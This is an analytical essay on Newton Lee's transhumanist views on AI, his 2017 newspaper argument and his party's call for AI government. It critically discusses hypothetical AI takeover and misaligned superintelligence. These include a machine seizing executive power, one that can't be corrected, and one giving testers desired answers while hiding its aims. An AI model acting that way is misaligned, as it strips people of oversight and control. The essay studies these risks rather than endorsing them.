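# Newton Lee's views on AI, human enhancement and the future of humanity

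## Who Newton Lee is and which statements are his own

Newton Lee is a computer scientist, editor and political organiser who argues that people should welcome artificial intelligence (AI) and use technology to change themselves. He chairs the California Transhumanist Party and edited *The Transhumanism Handbook* (2019), an 863-page collection by more than 70 contributors. Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. Other people wrote most of the Handbook, and some of the text circulated with Lee's name attached is unsigned, so assessing his views requires first working out which statements are his.

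### From expert systems to transhumanist politics

Lee studied computer science at Virginia Tech and specialised in AI. In the early 1980s that often meant expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *Newton Lee Editor & Author*, a biography on the Portobello Bookshop's site, lists two that he worked on, one on pharmacology and drug interactions at Virginia Tech and one for counterterrorism at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where he did research for the US Department of Defense. A longer biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Newton Lee*, dates his start at the institute to 1984 and mentions only research on the programming language Ada there, though both accounts may be true.

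In 1985 he moved to AT&T Bell Laboratories as a researcher in computer science and AI. According to both biographies, he created the laboratory's "first-ever commercial" AI tool there. Their wording is nearly identical, which suggests a common source, probably Lee himself, so the claim that the tool was the first may well rest on his word.

After that he worked mostly in children's software and entertainment. He was lead software engineer at Media Station, which made storybooks and games on CD-ROM, from 1992 to 1996, then spent ten years at The Walt Disney Company as senior producer and lead engineer. In 2003 he founded *Computers in Entertainment*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, and he edited it until 2018. The AI work that the biographies describe in any detail therefore dates from the 1980s. Three decades later,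 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go with neural networks, prompted his best-known essay on AI.

Lee entered transhumanist politics more recently, becoming education and media adviser to the United States Transhumanist Party in 2014. He also advised Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president in 2016 as a transhumanist. Since 2017 he has chaired the national party's California affiliate, the California Transhumanist Party, which held its first meeting in Burbank on January 27, 2018. All of Lee's relevant texts date from after 2014, so he wrote them all as an advocate with a post in the movement.

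### Four terms

Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, popularized the word "transhumanism". In 1957 he proposed it as the name for a belief that humanity could transcend itself "in its entirety", not only through scattered individuals. He described this as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The passage does not mention technology, which is central to transhumanism today. Although Huxley thought people would remain human, he expected their existence to differ from ours as much as ours differs from that of Peking man, an early human whose fossils come from a cave near Beijing.

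The party prints the passage at length on its website. Lee shows a shorter version in *Brave New World of Transhumanism*, a set of slides for a talk. Huxley wrote that the species can transcend itself "if it wishes", and that the new existence will be near once enough people share the belief. Lee's slide leaves out both conditions, the first without an ellipsis. Lee may have cut them only to save space, but the shorter version reads more like a prediction than Huxley's does.

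Human enhancement is the use of technology to give people abilities or lifespans beyond the normal human range, rather than to cure illness. Someone can favour enhancement without being a transhumanist. *The transhumanist prospect*, a chapter in *The Palgrave Handbook of the Philosophy of Aging*, makes this distinction and lists what transhumanists hope to achieve by intervening in ageing: freedom and self-control, making people "better than well", and overcoming the limits of human nature. Lee's offices place him among the transhumanists.

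Lee uses the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which he quotes in the South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo's China showdown* (2017), as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields, so a program that beats everyone at only one game is not a superintelligence.

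An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Lee uses the idea more loosely. His examples of "existential threats" in the same essay include nuclear weapons and global warming, but also illicit drugs and gang wars, which do great harm but don't threaten humanity's survival.

### The statements by date

The earliest relevant text is *Google It* (Lee, 2016), a collection of chapters by Lee and others on Google and its parent company Alphabet. The publisher's summary raises two questions that return in his later work. One is whether "King Solomon's challenge", a test of a machine's wisdom, will supersede the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people take it for a human. The other is whether transhumanism can reduce existential threats. The summary answers neither question, but it shows that Lee already had the Solomon idea a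 year before he presented it to newspaper readers.

Lee wrote two chapters of *Google It* that deal with transhumanism. *Google Versus Death* (Lee, 2016) is 75 pages long, far longer than a usual chapter. The other, chapter 31, covers the transhumanist platform and includes an interview with Istvan, in which the answers are Istvan's, not Lee's. David J. Kelley wrote all three chapters in the book's part on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

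The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published Lee's opinion article on May 21, 2017, two days before AlphaGo was due to play Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player. In it, Lee tells general readers not to fear AI. The article is the best evidence of his views because he alone signed it and it contains a complete, sustained argument. A note under the article gives his post with the US Transhumanist Party, so readers could see where he stood. The note also describes him as "editor-in-chief at the Association for Computing Machinery", which could suggest a larger role than editing one of its magazines. The question under the headline, whether it is time to "let the computers take over", may not be Lee's, since newspaper staff usually write such lines.

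*The Transhumanism Handbook* followed in July 2019 as an e-book and in August in hardcover. Lee alone signs four chapters:

- chapter 1, "Brave New World of Transhumanism", which runs to about 46 pages;
- chapter 6, "Beauty Is in the A.I. of the Beholder", on artificial intelligence and superintelligence;
- chapter 16, *In Search of Super Longevity and the Meaning of Life*, where "super longevity" is his term for lives far longer than today's, such as a thousand years;
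- chapter 28, *Cyborgs and Cybernetic Art*, of 14 pages.

Chapter 6 grew out of the newspaper essay. Its first two sentences are almost the same, its first reference is to the essay, and its other references run up to February 2019, so Lee was still working on the material then. The publisher, Springer, makes freely available only an opening sentence or two, an epigraph and a list of references from chapters 6 and 28, and these don't show what Lee concludes. The references for chapter 6 include the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind, a pledge against autonomous weapons and Google's own AI principles, but an author may cite such things to agree, to disagree or merely to report. The free part of chapter 28 gives the history of the word "cyborg" rather than a position, explaining that Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined it in 1960 in an article about self-regulating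 man-machine systems for space.

The slides have the same title as chapter 1 but are a separate text, not a summary of it. They are undated, but they show the 2019 Handbook, so Lee probably gave the talk in that year or later. Most of them hold a heading, a picture or a quotation, with few sentences of Lee's own. They are good evidence of what he chose to present, but they contain little of his argument for it.

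The party's website is harder to date. Its biography of Anca Selariu, a microbiologist and one of the party's leaders, says that she completed a mission in a replica Mars base on July 6, 2024. Someone therefore revised the page after that day, but the platform on it could be years older.

The 627-page third edition of *Counterterrorism and Cybersecurity* (Lee, 2024) surveys another field. The party's description of the book lists the intelligence community, cures for terrorism, war and peace, cyber warfare and the security of quantum computing, but does not mention AI or transhumanism. Lee's latest known public statement appears in a promotional article for this edition, Cyber Security News' *Sherlock Holmes Meets James Bond in Newton Lee's "Counterterrorism and Cybersecurity"*. After the assassination attempt on Donald Trump, he warned that adversaries and extremists could exploit the event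 to spread misinformation and incite violence. His books from 2025 and 2026 are a book on autism and the family and a health and wellness cookbook.

No statement by Lee on AI or transhumanism from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced. His latest dated text on either subject under his own name is the Handbook of July 2019, and his fullest public argument is the essay of May 2017. His stated views on AI are therefore between seven and nearly ten years old and predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He may have changed his mind since. The only sign that he has not is that the party he chairs was still promoting government by AI during the 2024 presidential race.

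### Editing is not endorsing

The Handbook has 66 chapters in eight parts. Lee's four chapters open the first four parts, which cover transhumanism in general, AI, long life, and biohacking and mental health. He has no chapters in the other four, which cover blockchain, the arts, society and ethics, and philosophy and religion. The Handbook discusses the ethics of enhancement at length, but other people wrote all the chapters in the part on ethics.

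Lee can't be assumed to agree with every chapter he edited. He wanted a range of views. The book is described as offering "both secular and religious points of view", and several chapters in its last part discuss whether and how Christians can be transhumanists. It also contains two political programmes. One is chapter 5, *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance*, by Gennady Stolyarov II, who chairs the US Transhumanist Party and offers the chapter on his website as his own essay. The other is chapter 66, in which Inessa Lee presents Equalism, a theory that advanced technology should distribute resources evenly. Rich Lee wrote chapter 30, on biohacking, so a citation to "Lee 2019" could refer to Newton Lee, Inessa Lee or Rich Lee.

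An unsigned page at the front of *The Transhumanism Handbook*, headed "About the Book", describes transhumanism as "the existential solution" to the long-term survival of the human race. Of all the sentences in the Handbook, this is the one most likely to be taken as Newton Lee's creed, but it doesn't appear in any of the chapters. Springer reuses the page in its catalogue. Lee probably wrote it, since the same page mentions humanity's "growing pains", a phrase he uses as a heading on several of his slides. But a shared phrase doesn't prove authorship, and publishers' staff often help write such pages, so it is safest to quote the sentence as the book's description and to draw only conclusions that his signed work also supports.

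The party platform needs even more care, because Lee's name is on it. The party says its eight socio-economic points, one of which would replace governments with supercomputers, are based on "Equalism theory by Inessa and Newton Lee". Elsewhere on the same page it introduces Inessa Lee as "an author" of the theory, which leaves room for a co-author, but she alone signs the chapter that explains it. It is therefore unclear how much of Equalism is Newton Lee's. The platform also represents a group, and Stolyarov records that even the three core ideals Lee presented at the party's first meeting were modified versions of the national party's.

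The platform can be used to confirm what Lee has said elsewhere, but not as the only evidence of his views. Rule by machines can be attributed to him because he suggests it under his own name in the South China Morning Post, though with a "perhaps". The abolition of inherited property appears in the platform but not in the essay, so it should be attributed to the party until Lee argues for it himself.

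Quotations in Lee's signed work raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. He ends the 2017 essay with a long passage from Bostrom, introduced with the words "To conclude", and by using it as his conclusion he adopts it. An epigraph commits him to less. The one for chapter 6 is a remark by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, that humanity needs a leap in technology because its behaviour is unlikely to improve fast enough. The remark fits the essay well, but the words and the reasoning are Hassabis's.

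## Why Lee says AI should be embraced and not feared

Lee published his case for welcoming AI two days before AlphaGo's match with Ke Jie, which AlphaGo won three games to none. Computers had already beaten the best human players at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Lee thought it "inevitable" that AI would surpass human intelligence, and he wanted newspaper readers to look forward to it.

### The argument of the 2017 essay

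The South China Morning Post essay is light in tone, with a woman engaged to a robot and a joke from *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, and Lee doesn't number his steps. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. Films such as *The Terminator*, and public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, have exaggerated the danger of AI.
2. Many existential threats come from human beings.
3. An intelligent machine is like a good doctor, and "will cure us, not kill us".
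4. At best, AI will supply the smartest teachers, doctors, police officers and rescuers, and may help people settle other planets. At worst, it will put people "on a leash" so that they stop hurting one another and destroying the Earth.
5. Never developing superintelligence would be a tragedy, as Nick Bostrom says.

Lee therefore concludes that people should embrace AI. His argument depends mainly on the comparison with a doctor, because a leash is the worst that can happen only if the AI is benevolent.

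Before discussing whether AI is dangerous, Lee considers what machines can do, starting with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he sensed "a new kind of intelligence" when the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it, which struck him as an "extremely human move". Lee then reports, citing Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, that a bug caused the move.

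Lee seems to have merged two matches. The references for his 2019 chapter on AI date the *Time* article to March 25, 1996, more than a year before the match he connects it with. Kasparov was describing a pawn move from a February 1996 match against Deep Blue, while the bug described in Silver's book produced a rook move in 1997. The mistake does little harm to Lee's joke that to err is both human and artificially intelligent. But a story about an expert mistaking a fault for insight is an odd choice for an essay meant to calm people. If the story shows anything about safety, it shows that a machine's behaviour can be a poor guide to what is going on inside it.

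The Go champion Lee Sedol said that robots would never understand the beauty of the game as humans do. Newton Lee thinks this is probably right but doesn't matter, because a self-driving car that never enjoys driving can still avoid accidents and rush people to hospital. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines need feelings to be competent. But it also weakens his case for embracing AI, because a machine that can do a job superbly without human feelings can do it without any human concern for others.

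### Exaggerated fears and human dangers

Lee blames Hollywood for part of the fear of AI. He may be right about the source, but a fear learned from films can still be justified. Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI* agrees with Lee that the *Terminator* films mislead, since machines are unlikely to destroy humanity out of aggression or revenge. But it also agrees with Bostrom that AI with abilities as broad as a person's would carry grave risks.

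Lee includes Hawking's and Musk's reasons for fearing AI but mostly leaves them unanswered. Hawking argued that an AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution would hold humans back. Musk argued that humanity owes its position to its intelligence and would probably not stay in charge if something else became more intelligent. Lee replies to Musk that humanity might be better off not in charge. In that reply, Lee accepts Musk's prediction and disputes only whether the outcome would be bad, so the reply can't show that Musk exaggerated.

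A simpler way to dismiss the fear is to deny that such machines will ever exist. The philosopher Luciano Floridi does this in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, where he calls true AI "utterly implausible". Lee can't make this argument because he has said that machines will inevitably surpass people.

Computer Go, Newton Lee's favourite evidence, may even count against him. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* uses its history to show how quickly machines can improve. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. Less than two decades later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander worries that general intelligence could follow a similar path, and that machines could quickly go from duller than most people to far beyond everyone. People would then have little time to find out whether the machines were safe.

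Lee could fairly answer, though he doesn't, that he objects to the tone and confidence of the warnings. Musk's remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon" suggests certainty and malice, and he had evidence of neither. An alarmed public might also reject medical tools that would save lives. But Lee would need some estimate of the risk to show that the fear is out of proportion, and he offers none.

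Instead he points to the harm that people do, such as nuclear weapons and global warming. But people also created AI, and it could cause harm too. For Lee's argument to work, AI would have to remove more danger than it adds. Zoltan Istvan, whose 2016 presidential campaign Lee advised, now thinks it would add more. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*, Istvan put the chance that AI will kill most human beings at 50 percent or more, probably within a decade. He suggested a figure of 8 to 12 percent for nuclear war. By those estimates, AI would add more danger than it removed even if it ended the risk of nuclear war.

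The numbers are poorly supported, however. Istvan chose 50 percent because he finds it "impossible to know" which way things will go, but that is no reason to think the two outcomes equally likely. His account of why AI would kill is also doubtful. He expects it to compete for resources and power like a predator, but animals became predators through natural selection, and an AI need not have the same drives. Still, the comparison shows that Lee never weighs one danger against the other.

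Human wickedness can also support conclusions Lee would not want. In Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that evolution built some of the worst human behaviour into the species, and he welcomes humanity's replacement. Lee wants AI to save people from themselves, so he needs a further reason to think a superior machine would preserve them.

### The machine as a good doctor

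The comparison with a doctor is supposed to give that reason, and it probably came naturally to Lee, since one of his first AI projects was the program on drug interactions at Virginia Tech. His later slides include a page headed "AI medical expert systems" and list him as responsible for AI in biology and medicine at his institute's wellness centre. But the comparison suits the systems Lee built better than the ones he is writing about. A pharmacologist could read the rules in a 1980s expert system and correct a bad one. AlphaGo, as Lee explains in the essay, worked out much of its play by playing against itself millions of times, and nobody can read its strategy in the same way.

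Patients have good reasons to trust doctors. Doctors generally want them to recover, and a doctor who harms them may end up in court or lose the right to practise. Patients can also get a second opinion or refuse treatment. Skill alone would not justify that trust, because a brilliant surgeon who didn't want the patient to recover would be more dangerous than a clumsy one. When Lee writes of a "good doctor", he assumes the goodness he needs to prove. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, saw this difficulty in the 1960s. He predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's last invention, provided, as Scientific American quotes him, that "the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it.

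Hawking put the problem more clearly in his last writings than in the remark Lee quotes. According to YHouse's *Symbiotic AI* (2018), he wrote that the real risk with AI "isn't malice, but competence". His example is a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill that is in the way. A superintelligence with goals slightly different from ours might treat people the same way. Hawking had already made the point in a Reddit question-and-answer session in 2015, so Lee could have answered it. Because a machine could harm people without malice, it doesn't help much to say that machines lack human vices. In a passage Lee quotes, the woman engaged to a robot tells an interviewer that she prefers "little mechanical defects" to human flaws, but a defect in a superintelligence's goals would not be small.

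The best defence of the comparison, which Lee does not make, is that people can build the missing safeguards. Medicine was once unregulated and often deadly, and became safer as societies added training, licences and liability. AI might become safer in the same way, and companies also want to sell machines that heal their customers. This hope is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on work that people still have to do, whereas Lee presents safety as something that comes with intelligence.

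By the end of 2026 the evidence on machine ability strongly favours Lee. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Anyone who doubted in 2017 that machines would outdo people at hard intellectual work should concede the point to Lee. But nobody has to trust the machine in mathematics, because a person or a simple program can check a proof line by line, whereas a patient can't check a treatment that way before taking it.

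The evidence on safety is much less comforting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a claim by Anthropic, a leading AI company, that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of safeguards or the training meant to give them good aims. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

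METR's verdict of low risk gives Lee's view some support, but it rests mainly on the limited abilities of today's machines. Lee's argument is about machines with far greater abilities, to which that reassurance would not apply.

### The worst case

Lee's worst case is a machine that restrains people for their own good. That is the worst a well-meaning machine would do, and it leaves out the outcomes people fear most. A superintelligence might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal, or it might do exactly what terrorists or a dictator ask of it. Even Istvan's quick list in the interview with Shapira is wider. He thinks AI might kill most people, help them, merge with them, or leave them behind like an anthill in a yard.

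Lee leaves misuse out of the essay's "at worst" case, which is strange because he has written at length about terrorism and cyberattacks. His 2024 book on those subjects includes advice on fighting deepfakes, according to Cyber Security News, so he knows that people can use AI to harm one another. The slides also begin with "Dystopia v. Utopia" and later show pairs of pictures under the heading "Applications of technologies", presumably to contrast good uses with bad ones.

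Perhaps Lee used "at worst" to mean the worst outcome that is at all likely, as people often do, since a newspaper column has no room for every remote possibility. If so, he should give readers a reason to think extinction and large-scale misuse are unlikely, and the only one he gives is the comparison with a doctor.

The leash is also more harmful than it sounds. An owner who finds the leash unnecessary can take it off the dog, but people under a superintelligence that misjudged what was good for them might have no way to make it reconsider.

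### What Bostrom's warning adds

Lee ends by quoting Bostrom, who says it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed superintelligence, because it could lead to unlimited space colonisation, uploaded minds and civilisations lasting billions of years. Bostrom did say this, but the quotation leaves out his concern about control. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, published three years before Lee's essay, Bostrom (2014) wrote that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protected human values, but that the problem of controlling one "looks quite difficult". He added that "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals.

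Bostrom wants superintelligence because the gains could be enormous, but fears it because a mistake could lose them all for good. Lee accepts the gains but leaves out the need to avoid such a mistake. Controlling superintelligence does not seem to have become easier since then. In an interview reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025), Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, says that people are much closer to working out how to build it than how to control it.

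Even if never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, it doesn't follow that people should build it soon. David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objects to the idea that humanity must either stop advanced AI or hurry towards its benefits. People could also wait until they know how to control it. If the benefits are as large as Bostrom says, waiting would lose only a small share of them. Suppose that a good future would last a billion years and that each year is equally valuable. A delay of fifty years would then lose one twenty-millionth of the total value, so it would be worth accepting if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than one in twenty million.

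A serious reply, which Lee doesn't give, is that the calculation gives people who might live in the distant future the same weight as people alive now, many of whom would die during the delay. For someone who hopes AI will soon make very long lives possible, a fifty-year delay could mean losing that chance. But that person also has the most to lose if superintelligence goes wrong. Istvan wants himself and his family to live indefinitely, and he told Shapira that this is why he won't accept a 50 percent chance of disaster.

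Even those most afraid of superintelligence may agree with Lee that never building it would be a tragedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that AI threatens humanity with imminent extinction, but Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* says that they too would regard never building a controllable superintelligence as a catastrophe. This is a critic's reading rather than something Yudkowsky and Soares say in the passages quoted, but if it is right, the real disagreement is about timing and control. The same critic rejects the goal itself, arguing that such a utopia would almost certainly involve the extinction of our species. People who share that view would not consider it a tragedy if Bostrom's planet-sized minds were never built.

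### Chapter 6 and the people Lee quoted

Chapter 6 of the Handbook, Lee's 2019 reworking of the essay, opens with Demis Hassabis's remark that people won't soon become less selfish and short-sighted, so they need "a quantum leap in technology like AI". This is a better argument than the essay's list of human dangers because it explains what AI is for. Its weakness is that the same selfish and short-sighted people would build and use the AI. A defender of Hassabis could point to vaccines and clean water, which saved huge numbers of lives without making anyone more generous, though vaccines don't have goals and are hard to use as weapons.

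The chapter's references seem to follow the order of the text, starting with the essay, Kasparov and Silver. A news report on AI researchers who vowed not to develop autonomous weapons and the text of their pledge come right after the warnings by Hawking and Musk. The AI principles of Google and Microsoft appear later. Lee therefore seems to have added material on weapons that was not in the essay to his passage on fear. The references don't show why he cited the pledge, and the chapter's opening doesn't establish that his view of the risk had changed.

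His slides, from 2019 or later, show no change either. They illustrate existential risk with an asteroid that has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting the Earth in 2135, and present AI as a tool for medicine. Zoltan Istvan's campaign, by contrast, put AI first in its list of existential risks, ahead of plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war.

In 2017 Lee presented Musk as a scaremonger and Hassabis as a hopeful voice who said that people want stronger opponents in order to improve. In September 2026 both men backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the development of AI, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Lee can therefore no longer use Hassabis as an example of someone who simply wants to press ahead. But their support doesn't refute Lee, since Amodei opposes a general pause and all three run companies that build AI. Lee could also cite David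 Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called Amodei's detailed November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Istvan goes further than Amodei. After years of writing optimistically about AI, he changed his mind while studying at Oxford, and he now says he would look at every way of stopping superintelligence, at least for now. He still wants less powerful AI, and wants the United States to develop it before China does. When Shapira asked whether he would support a treaty and hardware that would let a central authority pause AI, he said he supported it "one hundred percent" but thought it unrealistic because world leaders are too egotistical. Istvan, who was then running for governor of California, admitted that he rarely mentioned superintelligence to voters because it lost him votes.

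## Whether AI should judge and govern

In his 2017 essay, Lee moves quickly between the claims that AI can give good advice, that it can judge wisely and that it should rule. People can ignore advice. A judge's decision is binding, but other people write the law, hear appeals and can dismiss the judge. A ruler decides what the law is and controls its enforcement. A machine could therefore deserve trust as an adviser but not as a ruler.

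Lee is confident about AI advising and judging. In the South China Morning Post, he lists advisers, judges and even peacekeeping forces among the things AI will provide "at best". He is less certain about AI ruling, saying only "perhaps".

Advice can turn into rule, however. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) retells a cartoon in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the US government a plan to pay off the national debt within a year. The yogurt warns that any departure from the plan will wreck the economy. The government departs from it, and the economy collapses. The yogurt, which had foreseen the failure, demands supreme executive power in exchange for a rescue. The joke proves nothing, but officials who can't check a plan and are afraid to ignore it aren't really free to refuse it.

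### The King Solomon challenge

Lee thinks the Turing test is outdated because programs such as AlphaGo surpass people instead of merely imitating them. He would replace it with a "King Solomon challenge", which would prove an AI "not only to be intelligent, but wise too".

In the biblical story, two women claim the same baby, and Solomon orhis men to cut the child in two and give each woman half. One woman begs him to give the baby to her rival instead, while the other accepts the division. Solomon gives the child to the first woman. Lee remarks that a modern judge might order a DNA test, which couldn't show who the mother was if the women were identical twins. He concludes that "wisdom can trump science and technology". Solomon saw that the caring woman would be the best mother, whether or not she had given birth to the child.

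The women disagreed about whose baby it was, but in Lee's reading Solomon decides who would look after the baby best. Both questions have the same answer in the story, and Lee himself calls the caring woman "the real mother". But if the impostor had been kinder, Lee's principle would mean taking the baby from his mother. The principle isn't eccentric, since family courts do consider a child's interests, but few people would let a judge give a newborn to whichever claimant seemed kinder.

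Lee gives no rules for the challenge. If the test is simply to describe the dispute and see whether the machine finds Solomon's ruling, a language model trained on the Bible and its retellings can repeat the ruling from the story. Replacing the baby with a dog or a manuscript wouldn't help much, because the model could recognise the pattern. *The Flawed Turing Test*, a post on LessWrong, raises a similar problem for Turing's test. It uses Campbell's law, the principle that the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more they distort it. Similarly, developers who wanted their system to count as wise would train it on puzzles like Solomon's.

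A better test would use a case in which Solomon's trick fails. If both women knew the story, the impostor would also beg the king to spare the child, and their answers would reveal nothing. The judge would have to find another way to learn the truth, or decide fairly without it. Examiners would need many unpublished cases of this kind and a way to mark the answers. Readers of the Bible learn from the story itself that Solomon found the real mother. Examiners could be just as certain about a machine's verdict if they used disputes whose facts they knew but withheld from the machine. But no hidden fact settles who *ought* to have the child, so examiners would have to agree on what wisdom requires before they could test for it.

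Even a machine that passed every case would have shown only that it had good judgment, not that it had good aims. Solomon's threat worked because he could predict how a loving mother would react to danger to her child, and a kidnapper can predict that too. A machine that knew it was being tested would also have a reason to give the answers its examiners wanted, whatever it meant to do later. Discourse Magazine's *Beyond Turing* (2025) instead proposes a "Socrates Test" of whether an AI can recognise its own limits. That ability would be valuable in a judge, who must sometimes admit that the evidence is too thin to convict, but an AI with bad aims could have it too.

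Judges also have to give reasons so that the losing side can appeal. A quotation site credits Lee with predicting that humans will one day be unable to explain how a superintelligent computer makes its decisions, but it names no source, so the remark is weak evidence of his view. If he did write it, he expects a computer judge whose rulings nobody could properly challenge.

Someone can judge a case brilliantly and still govern badly. The Bible portrays Solomon less favourably as a king than as a judge. He conscripted labourers for his building projects, and after his death most of the tribes broke away when his son refused to lighten their burden.

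### "If humans were not in charge"

Lee argues for machine rule in one short paragraph. He says people cause wars, pollution and other dangers, so "perhaps humanity would be better off if humans were not in charge". His examples show that humans often govern badly. To show that machines would govern better, he needs evidence about machines, but he offers only a comparison with a good doctor.

The argument also makes no distinction between human governments as different as Denmark's and North Korea's. Their differences suggest that better institutions can greatly improve human government, so a machine would have to outperform well-run democracies, not just the average government.

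Lee adds that the universe did not elect humans to lead. He jokes that other species would side with the peasant woman in *Monty Python and the Holy Grail* who tells King Arthur, "Well, I didn't vote for you." But her objection to a king who rules without consent would apply equally to a computer, since nobody would have voted for it either.

A stronger case for Lee would start with his examples of failed cooperation. Most countries would gain if all of them cut emissions or gave up nuclear weapons, but each fears that the others will cheat. A machine that every side trusted could monitor such agreements, and perhaps enforce them, where no government trusts another to do so. That would be an important but limited use of AI under a treaty, and governments would still decide what the machine should enforce.

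### Equalism and the party platform

The California Transhumanist Party's socio-economic platform calls outright for AI to manage a centrally planned economy and distribute goods evenly. The party bases the platform on Equalism, a theory it credits to Inessa and Newton Lee. Machines would do all the work, which the party expects to end exploitation, and supercomputers would replace governments. The state would own land, businesses and the means of production. Nobody could inherit property, including intellectual property, and technology would make money unnecessary. The party also promises free healthcare and education, affordable housing and more "digital democracy".

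Some of these points conflict. The state would own every business even though supercomputers had replaced the government, and housing would be "affordable" in a society without money. The party may see some points as early steps and others as distant goals, but the list has no timetable.

According to Equalism, the uneven distribution of resources causes riots and wars. TechBullion's *E-Referendum on AI-Powered Economy*, an article about an online vote the party held in 2020, reports Inessa Lee's view that social stratification was the main cause of the George Floyd protests. Inequality surely contributed, but the protests began after a police officer killed a Black man, and equal incomes alone would not change how the police treat people.

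In the article's only quotation from Newton Lee alone, he calls for "establishing socioeconomic equality" and eradicating diseases, and does not mention rule by machines. In a statement credited to both Lees, they say that technology will bring global equality "when humans can overcome their greed". That condition is hard to reconcile with the Hassabis epigraph to Lee's 2019 chapter on AI, which assumes that people won't improve soon. People who had overcome their greed would have much less need for a machine to share things out, and any machine built before then would be built by greedy people.

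The 2020 vote also gives some idea of how digital democracy might work alongside supercomputers in government. The party asked Americans to vote on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), a tax on capital and free medical care. An AI system created by David J. Kelley, who had written chapters for Lee's *Google It*, was to collect and process the votes. The party called it the first AI governance system and gave out an email address where people could write to it.

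Perhaps voters would choose the goals and the computer would work out how to reach them, much as a civil service does. In that case people would still rule, and "replacing governments" would be an exaggeration. But if the computer merely took votes into account and then decided for itself, an election would be little more than an opinion poll. The 2020 vote doesn't show which would happen, because the party had no power to carry out the result. The test would be what happened when voters rejected a policy that the computer considered necessary. A computer that both governed and counted the votes would also have a conflict of interest in any vote on its own future.

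The party returned to the idea after the 2024 debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, when it proposed an "AI Government" on social media, according to TechBullion's *California Transhumanist Party Offers AI Governance amidst 2024 Presidential Race*. The article quotes Inessa Lee, not Newton Lee, in support. She called an AI government "the sanest alternative to Trump, Biden and his administration" and said, "They have no idea how to stop the inflation, but Artificial Intelligence does." The article also reports that she believes AI would govern impartially and rationally.

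But central banks already knew how to reduce inflation, mainly by raising interest rates, and US inflation had fallen from about 9 percent in mid-2022 to about 3 percent by the time of the debate. The hard part is that higher rates can put some people out of work, while inflation makes others poorer. A computer may forecast both effects accurately, but someone has to tell it how much each loss matters.

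Software isn't automatically impartial either. The economist Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, mentions an AI tool that overestimated the risk that African Americans would reoffend, and an Amazon recruitment tool that learned to favour men from ten years of mostly male applications. Human judges and managers have biases too, but examiners can run a program on thousands of test cases, which they can't do with a judge. That is a good argument for using AI as long as people supervise it.

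Tom Ross, the US Transhumanist Party's presidential candidate, offered a milder programme in the same article, one that does not require AI to replace the government. He wanted AI tutors, help for workers who lose their jobs to automation, and ways for people to earn money from their hobbies on sites such as Etsy.

### Whether a computer could plan the economy

The main economic objection to the platform dates from 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. Without private ownership of factories and materials, he said, there would be no market prices for them, so planners could not tell which way of making something wasted the least.

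Friedrich Hayek added that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) repeats Hayek's example of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know why. A planner would have to find out which users could most easily switch to another material, and many users wouldn't know how easily they could switch until a higher price made them try.

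Socialists have long answered that better computers would solve this "knowledge problem". The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote, "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer," and expected an answer in less than a second. More recently, Alibaba founder Jack Ma predicted that big data and AI would finally make a planned economy possible, in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process*.

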